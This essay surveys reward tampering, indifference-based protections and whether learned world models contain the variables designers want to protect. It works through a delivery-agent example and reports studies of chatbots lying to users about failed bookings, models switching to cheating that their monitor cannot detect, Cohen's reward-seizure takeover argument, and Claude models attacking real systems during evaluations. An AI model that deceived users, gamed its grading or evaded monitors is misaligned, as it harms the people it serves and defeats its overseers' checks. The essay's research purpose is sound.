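Removal can succeed when many proxies feed into one internal representation that researchers can find. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models which applicants to interview, using résumés that differed only in clues to race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but adding details about a real company, or telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, favouring Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

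For the open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They found the direction u in which average activations differed between two groups, and the value b halfway between the groups along that direction. They then moved every activation v to the halfway point:

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Doing this for race and gender at every layer reduced the gaps to below 2.5%, and usually to below 1%. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

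The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college such as Morehouse, which has mostly Black students. The researchers had found the direction using a separate set of simple artificial examples without college clues. The model therefore seems to turn different clues into a shared representation of race, so a single edit can deal with proxies that nobody listed.

Subliminal learning has a similar weak point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing one direction from the teacher's activations while it generates the data prevents nearly all of the transfer, whereas filtering the data afterwards does not.

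In both cases, the researchers edited the model after training. Further training might circumvent such an edit, as retraining the profession classifier partly did after LEACE. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained with such an edit in place would learn to encode the trait nonlinearly instead.

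## How an agent reaches the same result by another route

Suppose the delivery company has dealt with every proxy for the reward register, including the screen in the operators' office. The agent can still use a substitute, such as scanning one parcel many times, which need not be correlated with the register.

Locking the register so that nothing could change its number would show the difference between a proxy and a substitute. An agent that predicts its reward from the screen could no longer do harm by writing to the register, but an agent that scans parcels repeatedly would carry on as before. Better data can also fix a proxy, as in the mace example, but it doesn't help against a substitute. Even an agent that predicts the effects of its actions perfectly and has no incentive to touch the register can still earn reward from duplicate scans.

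### Four routes to unearned reward

A program works out the delivery agent's reward. It multiplies the number in the register by the number of scans, then adds a credit for each delivery that the scanner missed and the operators confirmed by hand. The agent can collect reward it hasn't earned in four ways:

- It can write a larger number into the register.
- It can alter the program, for example to double every total.
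- It can give the program false information by scanning a parcel repeatedly.
- It can mislead the operators into confirming deliveries that never happened.

Holding the register at a baseline removes the agent's incentive to edit it or to talk the operators into entering a higher number, because both plans work only through the register. But false credits and duplicate scans raise the total without changing the register.

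The company might try to protect a variable further downstream that all four routes affect, such as the total reward, but honest work affects that too. An agent that scored every plan as if its total reward were fixed would have no reason to deliver anything. Protecting the scan count has the same problem, because each real delivery adds a scan.

### Which arrows each remedy cuts

Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the link between the world and the program's information as a separate variable. They draw one diagram for tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns information into reward, and another for tampering with the function's inputs.

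In the delivery example, the reward function includes both the register and the program. The diagram has a chain for honest work, on the left, and a chain for reward-function tampering, on the right:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$$

Here $A_1$ is the agent's first action, $S_2$ is the state of the world after it, $\Theta^R_2$ is the reward function then in force, and $R_2$ is the reward.

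In input tampering, the agent leaves the reward function alone and falsifies what it receives. The function sees only an observation $O_2$, and $\Theta^O_2$ describes how that observation depends on the world:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

In one version of the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with them and then visiting the goal area.

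One remedy for reward-function tampering goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent scores its future plans with the reward function in force now, which cuts the arrow from $\Theta^R_2$ to the reward. However, a longer chain can survive:

$$A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

A new reward function would change what the agent does next, so an agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its current one. In the grid world, the function at first wrongly rewards rocks, and a visit to the user corrects it. An agent that foresees the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. To remove this incentive, designers can make the agent plan as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions. That agent neither avoids the user nor tampers with the function, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

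In another remedy, the agent treats what people tell it as evidence about the intended reward function, which the agent cannot change. This gives the agent a reason to seek more evidence. That is often welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

None of these remedies cuts the chain through $\Theta^O_2$. To cut it, Everitt and colleagues adopt Bill Hibbard's proposal to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has scanned one parcel a thousand times still believes it has delivered one parcel, so the extra scans earn nothing. If the agent also plans as though its way of forming beliefs will stay the same, it has no reason to deceive itself.

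| Remedy | Incentive it removes | Incentive that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Score plans with the current reward function, foreseeing later changes | Rewriting the function to get a higher score | Stopping people from correcting the function; falsifying inputs |
| Score plans with the current reward function, ignoring later changes | Influencing the function at all | Falsifying inputs |
| Learn the intended reward function from people | Changing the function | Pressing people for information; falsifying inputs |
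| Base the reward on the agent's beliefs, ignoring later changes in how it forms them | Falsifying inputs | Changing the function; reaching beliefs that the function misreads |

Designers can combine the remedies to remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering if certain assumptions hold. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The screen in the operators' office breaks this assumption. If the operators send out more vans whenever the displayed number is high, the agent has a reason to raise the number even though it scores its plans with the old number.

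The remedies also don't help designers choose a good reward function. If the function counts deliveries that the operators have confirmed, whether or not the parcels arrived, the agent can increase its reward by misleading the operators, even when its own beliefs are accurate. Everitt and colleagues leave this problem open. They also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents improve, since a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences.

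### How many routes the designers have to cover

Suppose editing the register is worth 10 to the delivery agent, misleading the operators is worth 9, and honest work is worth 4. The agent can do only one of these, and a protected route is worth nothing to it.

| Protected | Editing the register | Misleading the operators | Honest work | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 | 4 | Edits the register |
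| The register | 0 | 9 | 4 | Misleads the operators |
| The operators' confirmations | 10 | 0 | 4 | Edits the register |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 4 | Works honestly |

Protecting only the register leaves the agent 1 unit worse off and gets the company no extra deliveries. If the company monitors only the register, it will see the tampering stop and may think it has solved the problem. This example assumes the agent's world model represents the register and the operators separately.

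Let $h$ be the worth of honest work and $v_i$ the worth of route $i$. The agent works honestly only if

$$v_i < h \quad \text{for every unprotected route } i$$

The company therefore doesn't have to cover every route. It can ignore one worth 3, and it can make a better one worth less than honest work instead of protecting it. For example, spot checks could do this to misleading the operators if they reduced its worth to the agent by more than 5 units. But these margins can disappear. If heavy snow reduces the worth of honest work from 4 to 2, the agent switches to the route worth 3, even though the protections haven't changed.

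The more routes an agent has that are better for it than honest work, the harder it is for designers to cover them all. If there are ten such routes and the designers have an independent 90% chance of noticing each one, they have only about a 35% chance of noticing all ten.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* sets out the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that blocking one route after another will keep failing as an AI becomes more capable. In the article's example, an AI built to make people happy starts by telling jokes and helping people take out the garbage. As it improves, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a 100-unit penalty for doing so. The AI turns to cocaine, and when they penalise the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one.

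The programmers then forbid the AI to force drugs on anyone. It plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin. After another penalty it goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems to be solved. Eventually the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it considers altering people's brains directly.

The AI chose each banned strategy because the strategy scored highly. A slightly different strategy that falls just outside the ban is likely to score highly for the same reason. Yudkowsky compares this to people who respond to a new law by doing the closest thing that is still legal.

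The argument depends on three assumptions. First, the AI must be searching for ways to achieve a goal, so that it may find another when one is blocked. Second, the domain must contain too many alternatives for the designers to check them all. In noughts and crosses, they can check every square and confirm that no other square can substitute for the centre. Third, the AI must lack an exact definition of what the designers value. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't have to keep forbidding bad moves.

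A mathematical result supports the assumption about rich domains. A reward is hackable if some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward, which is the one the designers want. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues. If an agent chooses from a finite list of policies, then apart from some special cases there is an imperfect but informative reward that is not hackable. If its choices include some policy and every slight variation on it, an informative reward can avoid being hackable only by ranking policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorems don't show whether a particular agent would find a way to hack its reward, or how much harm the hacking would do.

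An agent that is indifferent to its register still aims for a higher total, so it has as much incentive to use the other routes as it would if the designers had penalised register edits. Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures* seeks a general way to stop harmful incentives from arising, and suggests utility indifference to shutdown as a possible starting point. As with Armstrong's detonator, indifference to the shutdown itself would remove the incentive to prevent it by any route. Reward is harder to treat this way, because the delivery agent delivers parcels in order to raise its total. MONA, for example, removes only the incentives that work through later states.

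Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that any design that maximises one quantity while forbidding a list of methods looks doomed anyway. He took the problem as a reason to build systems that don't maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky suspected that those systems would also turn out to maximise something over a rich domain.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests that an AI could learn the general rule behind a series of bans. A cleaning robot that is forbidden to break white, blue or red vases should conclude that it must not break any vase. A commenter objected that this works only if the intended rule is simpler than the loophole. When people deliver reward by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the data may be that the button press is the goal.

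The cycle can also end if the agent doesn't search well enough to find another route, if the remaining routes take more effort than honest work, or if the incentive disappears. Experiments with language models show each of these endings, as well as the cycle itself.

### A chatbot that stopped lying and started discouraging

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get good feedback from simulated users. In one task, a user asks the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool fails. Users can't see the failure, and they tend to give bad feedback if the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

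The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Both strategies avoid the bad feedback for admitting the failure, but discouragement is harder to recognise as harmful than lying.

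Filtering reduced harmful behaviour in many of the tests, although no version of the filter worked best in all of them. Adding standard safety data had little effect on harmful behaviour in a therapy task, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

An agent can also mislead only some of its users. In the therapy task, Williams and colleagues set up the simulation so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users and give them such advice, while behaving well with the rest. All the users were simulated by language models, so the experiments don't show how often real feedback would have these effects.

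### Penalising or patching one way to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is measured. *Countdown-Code* (2026) introduced an environment for studying reward hacking, in which a model works on arithmetic puzzles and submits both a solution and the test that checks it. The model can therefore get full reward without solving the puzzle it was given.

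Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B in this environment. Their monitor could detect only one of three kinds of cheating. Without a penalty, the model learned to cheat in the detectable way in most of its answers. With a penalty, it stopped cheating that way but cheated in a different way in about 26% of its answers. The size of the penalty made little difference. Anyone relying on the monitor might have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

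Before this training, the model already cheated in the detectable way in 2.0% of its answers and in the way that later replaced it in 1.6%.

Penalising detected hacking worked better in *Countdown-Code*, where honest performance recovered and continued to improve. But the methods required some access to the true reward or some information about whether the model had cheated. A company that could always tell whether its AI had cheated would have much less need to protect individual variables.

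Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, closed loopholes instead of penalising their use. They trained a coding model on programming problems whose incomplete tests had three known loopholes. When the model was cheating on about 40% of the problems, they made copies and continued to train each one with a different pair of loopholes closed. Sixty steps later, the copies were exploiting their remaining loopholes on 49% to 61% of the problems, which accounted for 85% to 91% of their cheating. Cheating was already increasing when the researchers made the copies, but closing two of the three loopholes did not bring it down.

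Beigi and colleagues trained another copy of the model with complete tests, so that it gained nothing by cheating. Its rate of cheating fell from 40% to 3%. But when they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, it was cheating on 25% of the problems again within 22 steps. The original model had taken 164 steps to reach that level. Removing the incentive had nearly stopped the cheating, but when the researchers questioned the model directly, it could still recognise loopholes about as well as before.

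Ward and colleagues also tried letting the model cheat in the detectable way during training. They added two sets of new parameters to the model and updated only one of them whenever the monitor flagged an answer. The model kept cheating in the detectable way in up to 38% of its answers during training, but it did not take up the other kinds of cheating. Almost all cheating stopped when the researchers removed that set of parameters after training. The method may work because the detectable kind still earned full reward, so the model gained little by switching to another.

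### When the agent doesn't find or use a substitute

An agent can't learn to exploit a route that it never tries. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model to answer maths problems, with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no solution at all. The researchers predicted which kind of empty answer the model would exploit first by calculating its exposure:

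$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,q$$

Here N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of answers in which the untrained model uses the trick, and q is the chance that the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that the model uses 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A trick used 1% of the time and accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The model should therefore learn the less reliable trick first.

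In the main experiments, the model exploited the judge in 12 runs, each time starting with the trick that had the highest exposure. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. The original model gave only 19 empty answers in 174,760 and didn't learn to exploit the judge, so Lyu and colleagues had to add empty answers to its earlier training data to study the problem.

They then repeated four runs with one trick blocked. In two runs, they blocked the trick the judge accepted most often. The model had not exploited that trick first in the original runs, so blocking it did not change which trick the model exploited first. In the other two, they blocked the trick the model had exploited first, and it took up a different one after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Weak search therefore protects the judge only while the model rarely tries any of the remaining tricks. *Countdown-Code* likewise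 found that removing examples of cheating from the earlier training data kept cheating near zero during reinforcement learning.

Closing several routes at once can also work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, long computing tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. They took shortcuts in 6.5% of runs. Thaman then restricted access to files, protected the grading system, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. Together, these measures reduced the rate by 87.7%, to 0.8%, while the models succeeded about as often as before. The most effective single measure reduced it by 41.5%.

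However, Thaman did not train the models in the protected environment, so unlike the models in the other experiments, they had no chance to learn from experience which routes remained open. Thaman expects such measures to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding new shortcuts. An honest solution then typically took 23 actions instead of 12, and all 13 models took shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, the model in Lyu and colleagues' experiments exploited the judge only on hard problems. Correct answers to those problems were rare, so each accepted trick influenced training about 2.6 times as much as one on an easy problem.

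## When the learned world model has no variable that matches the intended one

The comparison of routes to unearned reward assumed that the delivery agent's world model represents the register and the operators separately. Designers can ensure this by writing the world model themselves. But most modern agents learn their world models, and a learned model divides up the world in whatever way helps it predict its training data. Designers have to find a variable among the numbers the model computes before they can protect it, and it may not be there.

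### One variable where the designers expected two

Let R be the number in the register, and let H be the operators' approval, measured as the number they think the agent's work deserves. Throughout training, the operators keep the register up to date, so R and H are always equal. Suppose the world model has room for only one number to describe both. The sum and the difference of R and H together determine each of them:

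$$R = \frac{(R+H)+(R-H)}{2}, \qquad H = \frac{(R+H)-(R-H)}{2}$$

R − H is always zero in the training data, so a learner that compresses its data keeps R + H and drops R − H. Half of R + H then gives the right value for both R and H.

A few exceptions in the data might not change this. If R and H have equal variance and correlation ρ, their difference accounts for a share (1 − ρ)/2 of their total variance. At a correlation of 0.99 that share is 0.5%, and a learner with limited capacity may do better to represent something else.

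Now suppose the designers want the agent to seek approval but gain nothing by changing the register. They score each day as R + H, with R held at a baseline of 5. If the world model contains only the sum, they can hold only the sum at a baseline, which here is 10:

| Plan | R | H | Score with R held at 5 | Score with R + H held at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual service | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Better service | 5 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
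| Write 9 in the register | 9 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Write 9 in the register and anger the operators | 9 | 1 | 6 | 10 |

The agent chooses better service when R is held fixed, but when the sum is held fixed, every plan scores 10, so the protection also removes the agent's reason to earn legitimate approval.

In the last row, the register has risen by 4 and approval has fallen by 4. The sum is still 10, so the world model treats this as an ordinary day. The agent has no motive to cause this outcome, but it can't recognise it either, so a trivial advantage such as a shorter drive to the depot would be enough to make it prefer a plan that leads to it. The protection doesn't specify what should happen when R and H differ, even after the agent has learned to distinguish them.

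### Reading the variable out of the model

The designers might not notice that the register has no variable of its own. They could train a probe, a small program that estimates a quantity from a model's internal numbers, to find R. The probe would be right on every training example, but so would a probe for H, because both would halve the same sum.

The company could instead train a "reporter" that takes the agent's internal numbers as input and answers questions such as "Has anyone tampered with the register?" The training examples would have to be cases in which the operators know the answer. From these, the reporter might learn to translate what the world model represents, or it might learn to predict what the operators would conclude from the screen in their office. These two possible reporters give the same answers whenever the operators are right, but they differ when tampering has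 fooled the operators, which is when the company most needs the answer.

Paul Christiano and other researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. The agent's model may well contain the information, but the examples people can check don't determine which way of translating it is correct.

### The number or what the number stands for

Even if a world model has separate variables for R and H, it doesn't determine which one the agent should pursue. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent is likely to pursue the wrong one.

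Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. At least two models explain everything the agent has observed:

- In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box.
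- In the proximal model, the reward is the number the camera sees.

The agent can test the two models by holding a card with a different number in front of the camera. The distal model predicts that the reward will match the box, and the proximal model predicts that it will match the card. The reward matches the card, which refutes the model the designers wanted. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees.

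The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it looks for information that is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the proximal model.
4. Testing the two models is cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would secure its reward for good.
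6. The agent would win a contest with people who tried to stop it.

The first four lead to the experiment, and the last two make the result catastrophic. Cohen expects the agent to take over whatever resources could help it guard the camera, since it would value even a tiny increase in the chance of keeping its reward.

A simple calculation shows how the second and fourth assumptions work together. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the proximal model, g the extra reward per step it could get if that model is true, T the number of steps left, and c the cost of the experiment. Testing is worthwhile when

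$$p\,g\,T > c$$

If p is 0.01 and g is 0.1, an agent with 1,000 steps left would give up to 1 unit of reward for the test, while an agent with five steps left would give up to only 0.005.

Whether the third assumption holds depends on the agent's surroundings. Cohen thinks it would fail for a chess program. A model in which reward comes from winning is far simpler than one in which a computer on a planet simulates a chess game and records who won. An agent that does practical work among cameras and computers has to model these things anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. The delivery agent, with its scanners and register, is more like this agent than like the chess program.

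One of the podcast's hosts asked whether designers could cover the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message would also have to reach the agent, perhaps through a button. The proximal model would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the new data just as well. Enough such changes might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would disregard it. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether that is a reasonable approach.

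The agent could also link its reward to something between the camera and its own program, such as the signal in a wire. If designers then made it indifferent to the camera's view, it would still have a reason to tamper with the wire. They would need to know which of these models the agent had adopted before they could choose the variable to protect.

### Whether a trained model represents reward at all

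Some researchers doubt that a trained agent would try to get reward. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the agent. The finished agent may not contain a variable for reward, and might instead pursue something that coincided with reward during training, such as parcels arriving on time. Critics of Cohen's argument compare the agent to a monk who knows that a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because taking it would change what the monk cares about.

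An agent that maximises a path-specific objective is indifferent to the register, but if the critics are right, training on that objective might produce an agent that maximises something else. Such an agent could tamper with the register even if it didn't care about reward, to stop further training from changing its goals.

Cohen answers that some tasks require an agent to work out what earns reward as it goes along. An agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, has to spend its first attempts forming and testing ideas about how to score. Hear This Idea also raises the comparison with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making them care much about doing so. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and learns only from lives actually lived, so it has had no time to adapt anyone to sperm banks, for example, whereas a training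 algorithm with a world model can test an agent in imagined situations and correct it wherever it fails to collect reward.

The two sides disagree mainly about how thoroughly training will eliminate agents that pursue something other than reward. After Beigi and colleagues retrained the coding model with complete tests, it could still recognise loopholes, so a model can keep information about its grading that it has mostly stopped using. This doesn't show that the model was pursuing a high grade.

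### A test for whether the variables match

Causal abstraction offers a more exact way to check whether a network contains the variables in a designer's diagram. A translation map τ turns the network's internal state into values for the variables in the diagram. The diagram is a good abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention in the diagram:

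$$\tau\big(N_{i}(x)\big) = A_{\omega(i)}(x)$$

Here N is the network, A is the designers' diagram, x is the input, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the diagram.

In practice, researchers test this by swapping parts of the network's state between inputs:

1. Choose the part of the internal state that is supposed to represent a variable.
2. Run the network on a second input and record the value of that part.
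3. Run the network on the first input, but insert the recorded value.
4. Compare the output with what the diagram predicts for the same swap.

Suppose the delivery agent's network predicts R + H. On Monday both are 5, and on Tuesday both are 9. The designers want to copy only the register from Tuesday into Monday, which should give 9 + 5 = 14 according to their diagram. If the network stores only the sum, copying the sum gives 18 and leaving it alone gives 10. The test shows that the register has no variable of its own, even though R and H were equal on both days.

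This works because the designers are looking for a part of the network they can copy directly. But networks often spread information across many neurons, so researchers usually let the map recombine the neurons before the swap. The recombinations they allow determine what the test can show.

### When any translation is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the translation map, the usual form of the test is almost empty. Any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that:

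- there are only countably many possible inputs, as with text;
- no layer of the network loses information about the input;
- every output is reachable from some state of each layer;
- the network's neurons can be divided up to match the order of steps in the algorithm.

If each internal state corresponds to exactly one input, a complicated enough map can in effect look up the input, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose a new state that produces the required output. The map then performs the computation that the designers attribute to the network.

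Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the right one. With a flexible map, this algorithm perfectly matched Pythia models of every size before training, when their weights were random. It also partly matched the two smallest models after training, although they never learn the task.

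The largest of these models, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most flexible map gave a nearly perfect match at every step, even before the model began to learn. A linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the network's internal space, followed the model's performance much more closely.

The flexible maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. In a separate task, a network judges whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal. One of the three proposed algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy on this task with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their most flexible map was too small in that case.

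They recommend linear maps where there is reason to believe that a network encodes the relevant information linearly, but they have no general rule for how much complexity to allow. The failure on new names suggests that the delivery company could check whether a map that finds "the register" in data from one depot also finds it at a depot whose data was not used to fit the map. Passing would not prove that the network has such a variable, but a map that has only memorised its examples would probably fail.

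### Whether learned features match human concepts

Designers can also start from the network and ask which concepts it has learned. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, f lists how strongly each feature is active, and S penalises having many active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name such as "German cities" or "legal language".

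Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that even a large dictionary does not contain a model's true basic concepts, contrary to what researchers had hoped. They compared eight dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one to find out what the larger one added. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something, while others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already contained similar features.

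The bigger dictionaries were more complete, but their features were not more basic. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty on active features favours the larger dictionary, although "blue square" is not a more basic concept than "blue". Leask and colleagues trained further autoencoders on the features and found many such combinations. A feature for "Einstein", for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

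For the delivery agent, a small dictionary might have one feature for a high register and another for pleased operators. A larger dictionary might have a feature for "high register and pleased operators", which would be active on most good days. If designers held only the "high register" feature at a baseline, the combined feature could still carry the same information.

The pressure to use few features also causes feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive in cases that a more specific one covers. A feature for words beginning with S might not respond to "short" if that word has its own feature. Similarly, a feature that seems to mean "somebody has changed the register" might miss one kind of change, even though its name fits nearly every example the designers looked at.

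These results concern the dictionaries that researchers fit to a model, and they don't prove that the model itself lacks the concepts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists and advise choosing the dictionary's size to suit the task. Other experiments have found internal variables that match human ones well. The race and gender directions that Karvonen and Marks removed from language models responded to clues that weren't used to find them. A small language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello learned to represent the positions of the pieces. When researchers edited that representation, the model's predictions changed to suit the edited board, even for positions that could not have come up in training.

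### Why capable agents may need the right variables

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses the Othello model among other cases. It proves that an agent must have learned the causal structure relevant to its task if it can do well under a large enough range of changes to its environment. Each change is either an intervention on a single variable or a mixture, in which one of several such interventions happens at random. The agent knows what has changed but gets no new training.

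The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the delivery agent decides each evening whether to fit winter tyres. Fitting them is worth 1 if the roads freeze and 0 if they don't, while keeping the ordinary tyres is worth 0.3 either way. Testers tell the agent that the night will be cold with probability q, and that otherwise road crews will keep the roads free of ice. If cold nights freeze the roads with probability p, winter tyres are the better choice whenever

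$$q\,p > 0.3$$

An optimal agent that switches to winter tyres at q = 0.5 is therefore acting on a p of 0.6. With enough questions of this kind, the testers can reconstruct every cause of the agent's utility, including those the agent never observes directly, and how those causes affect one another. If the agent is only nearly optimal, they get an approximate diagram that may leave out weak causal links.

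An agent that represents only R + H would fail such tests, because it would plan badly if somebody reset the register without asking the operators, or if the operators changed their minds and left the register alone. An agent that plans well under both changes has to distinguish R from H, as long as both affect its utility. This is a serious reply to the worry about missing variables, because the agents with the most dangerous plans are also likely to be the most adaptable.

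However, the theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, such as choosing tyres for tomorrow's weather. That excludes tasks like editing a register, where the agent can influence the variable, and indifference methods are meant for such variables. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that if an agent can pursue many different goals over several steps, its behaviour similarly reveals a model of how its actions change the world, though an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead needs no such model.

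The theorem also doesn't cover variables that don't affect the agent's utility. Suppose the operators' understanding of what the agent is doing never influences its reward. The agent can then be perfectly robust without representing that understanding, so its model may have no such variable for designers to hold fixed, even if the operators' understanding is the underlying concern.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't tell designers where to find a variable inside the network. Richens and Everitt show that an agent's policy contains the same information as a causal diagram. Anyone who could observe the agent's decisions under every intervention could recover the diagram, but the network might still store R and H mixed together in a way that no simple edit can separate.

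### A known distinction, wrongly applied

A model can also represent the right distinction but misjudge which side of it a case falls on. During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026), the company's first account, attributed the attacks largely to the models' belief that their targets were part of a simulation.

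Anthropic revised this explanation in an assessment published in September. It found that the models had tended to discount or misread evidence that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real when they saw the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

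The incidents were failures of judgement by models following instructions. They were not failures of an indifference design, because nobody had designed these models to be indifferent to a protected variable. They still show that a safeguard can depend on a model's own classification. A rule against attacking real systems gives little protection if the model classifies a real system as simulated.

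Anthropic also ran into the translation problem when it tried to establish what the models had believed. Its July account had relied on their written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Its analysis of the models' internal activations suggested that what Mythos 5 wrote was sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state, but Anthropic calls this evidence weak.

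## When the world model changes after the protection is set

Suppose the delivery company has found a variable for the reward register in the agent's world model and made the agent indifferent to that variable. The agent keeps learning and may later adopt a better model that doesn't have the variable. Researchers call a change in a model's variables and categories an ontology shift.

The old variable may split if the agent discovers that the register holds two numbers that had always been equal, one for ordinary parcels and one for express parcels. It may merge with another variable if the register and the office screen turn out to display the same database entry. It may also disappear if the agent finds a better way to predict its reward and stops modelling the register.

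The world can also change while the old variable stays accurate, for example when the company moves its reward system to new servers. A program that alerts the designers whenever the agent adds or drops a variable could miss this change, because the agent may already have variables for the new servers. The company would also have to review the protection whenever it changed its own equipment.

### Translating a new model into the old one

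*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a procedure for carrying an agent's utility function from an old model to a new one, where both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models.

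The procedure looks for a map φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map $\phi^{-1}$ in the other direction. With good maps, either model can stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The procedure chooses the two maps that minimise the total error of such predictions:

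$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when the prediction is perfect. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it translates to.

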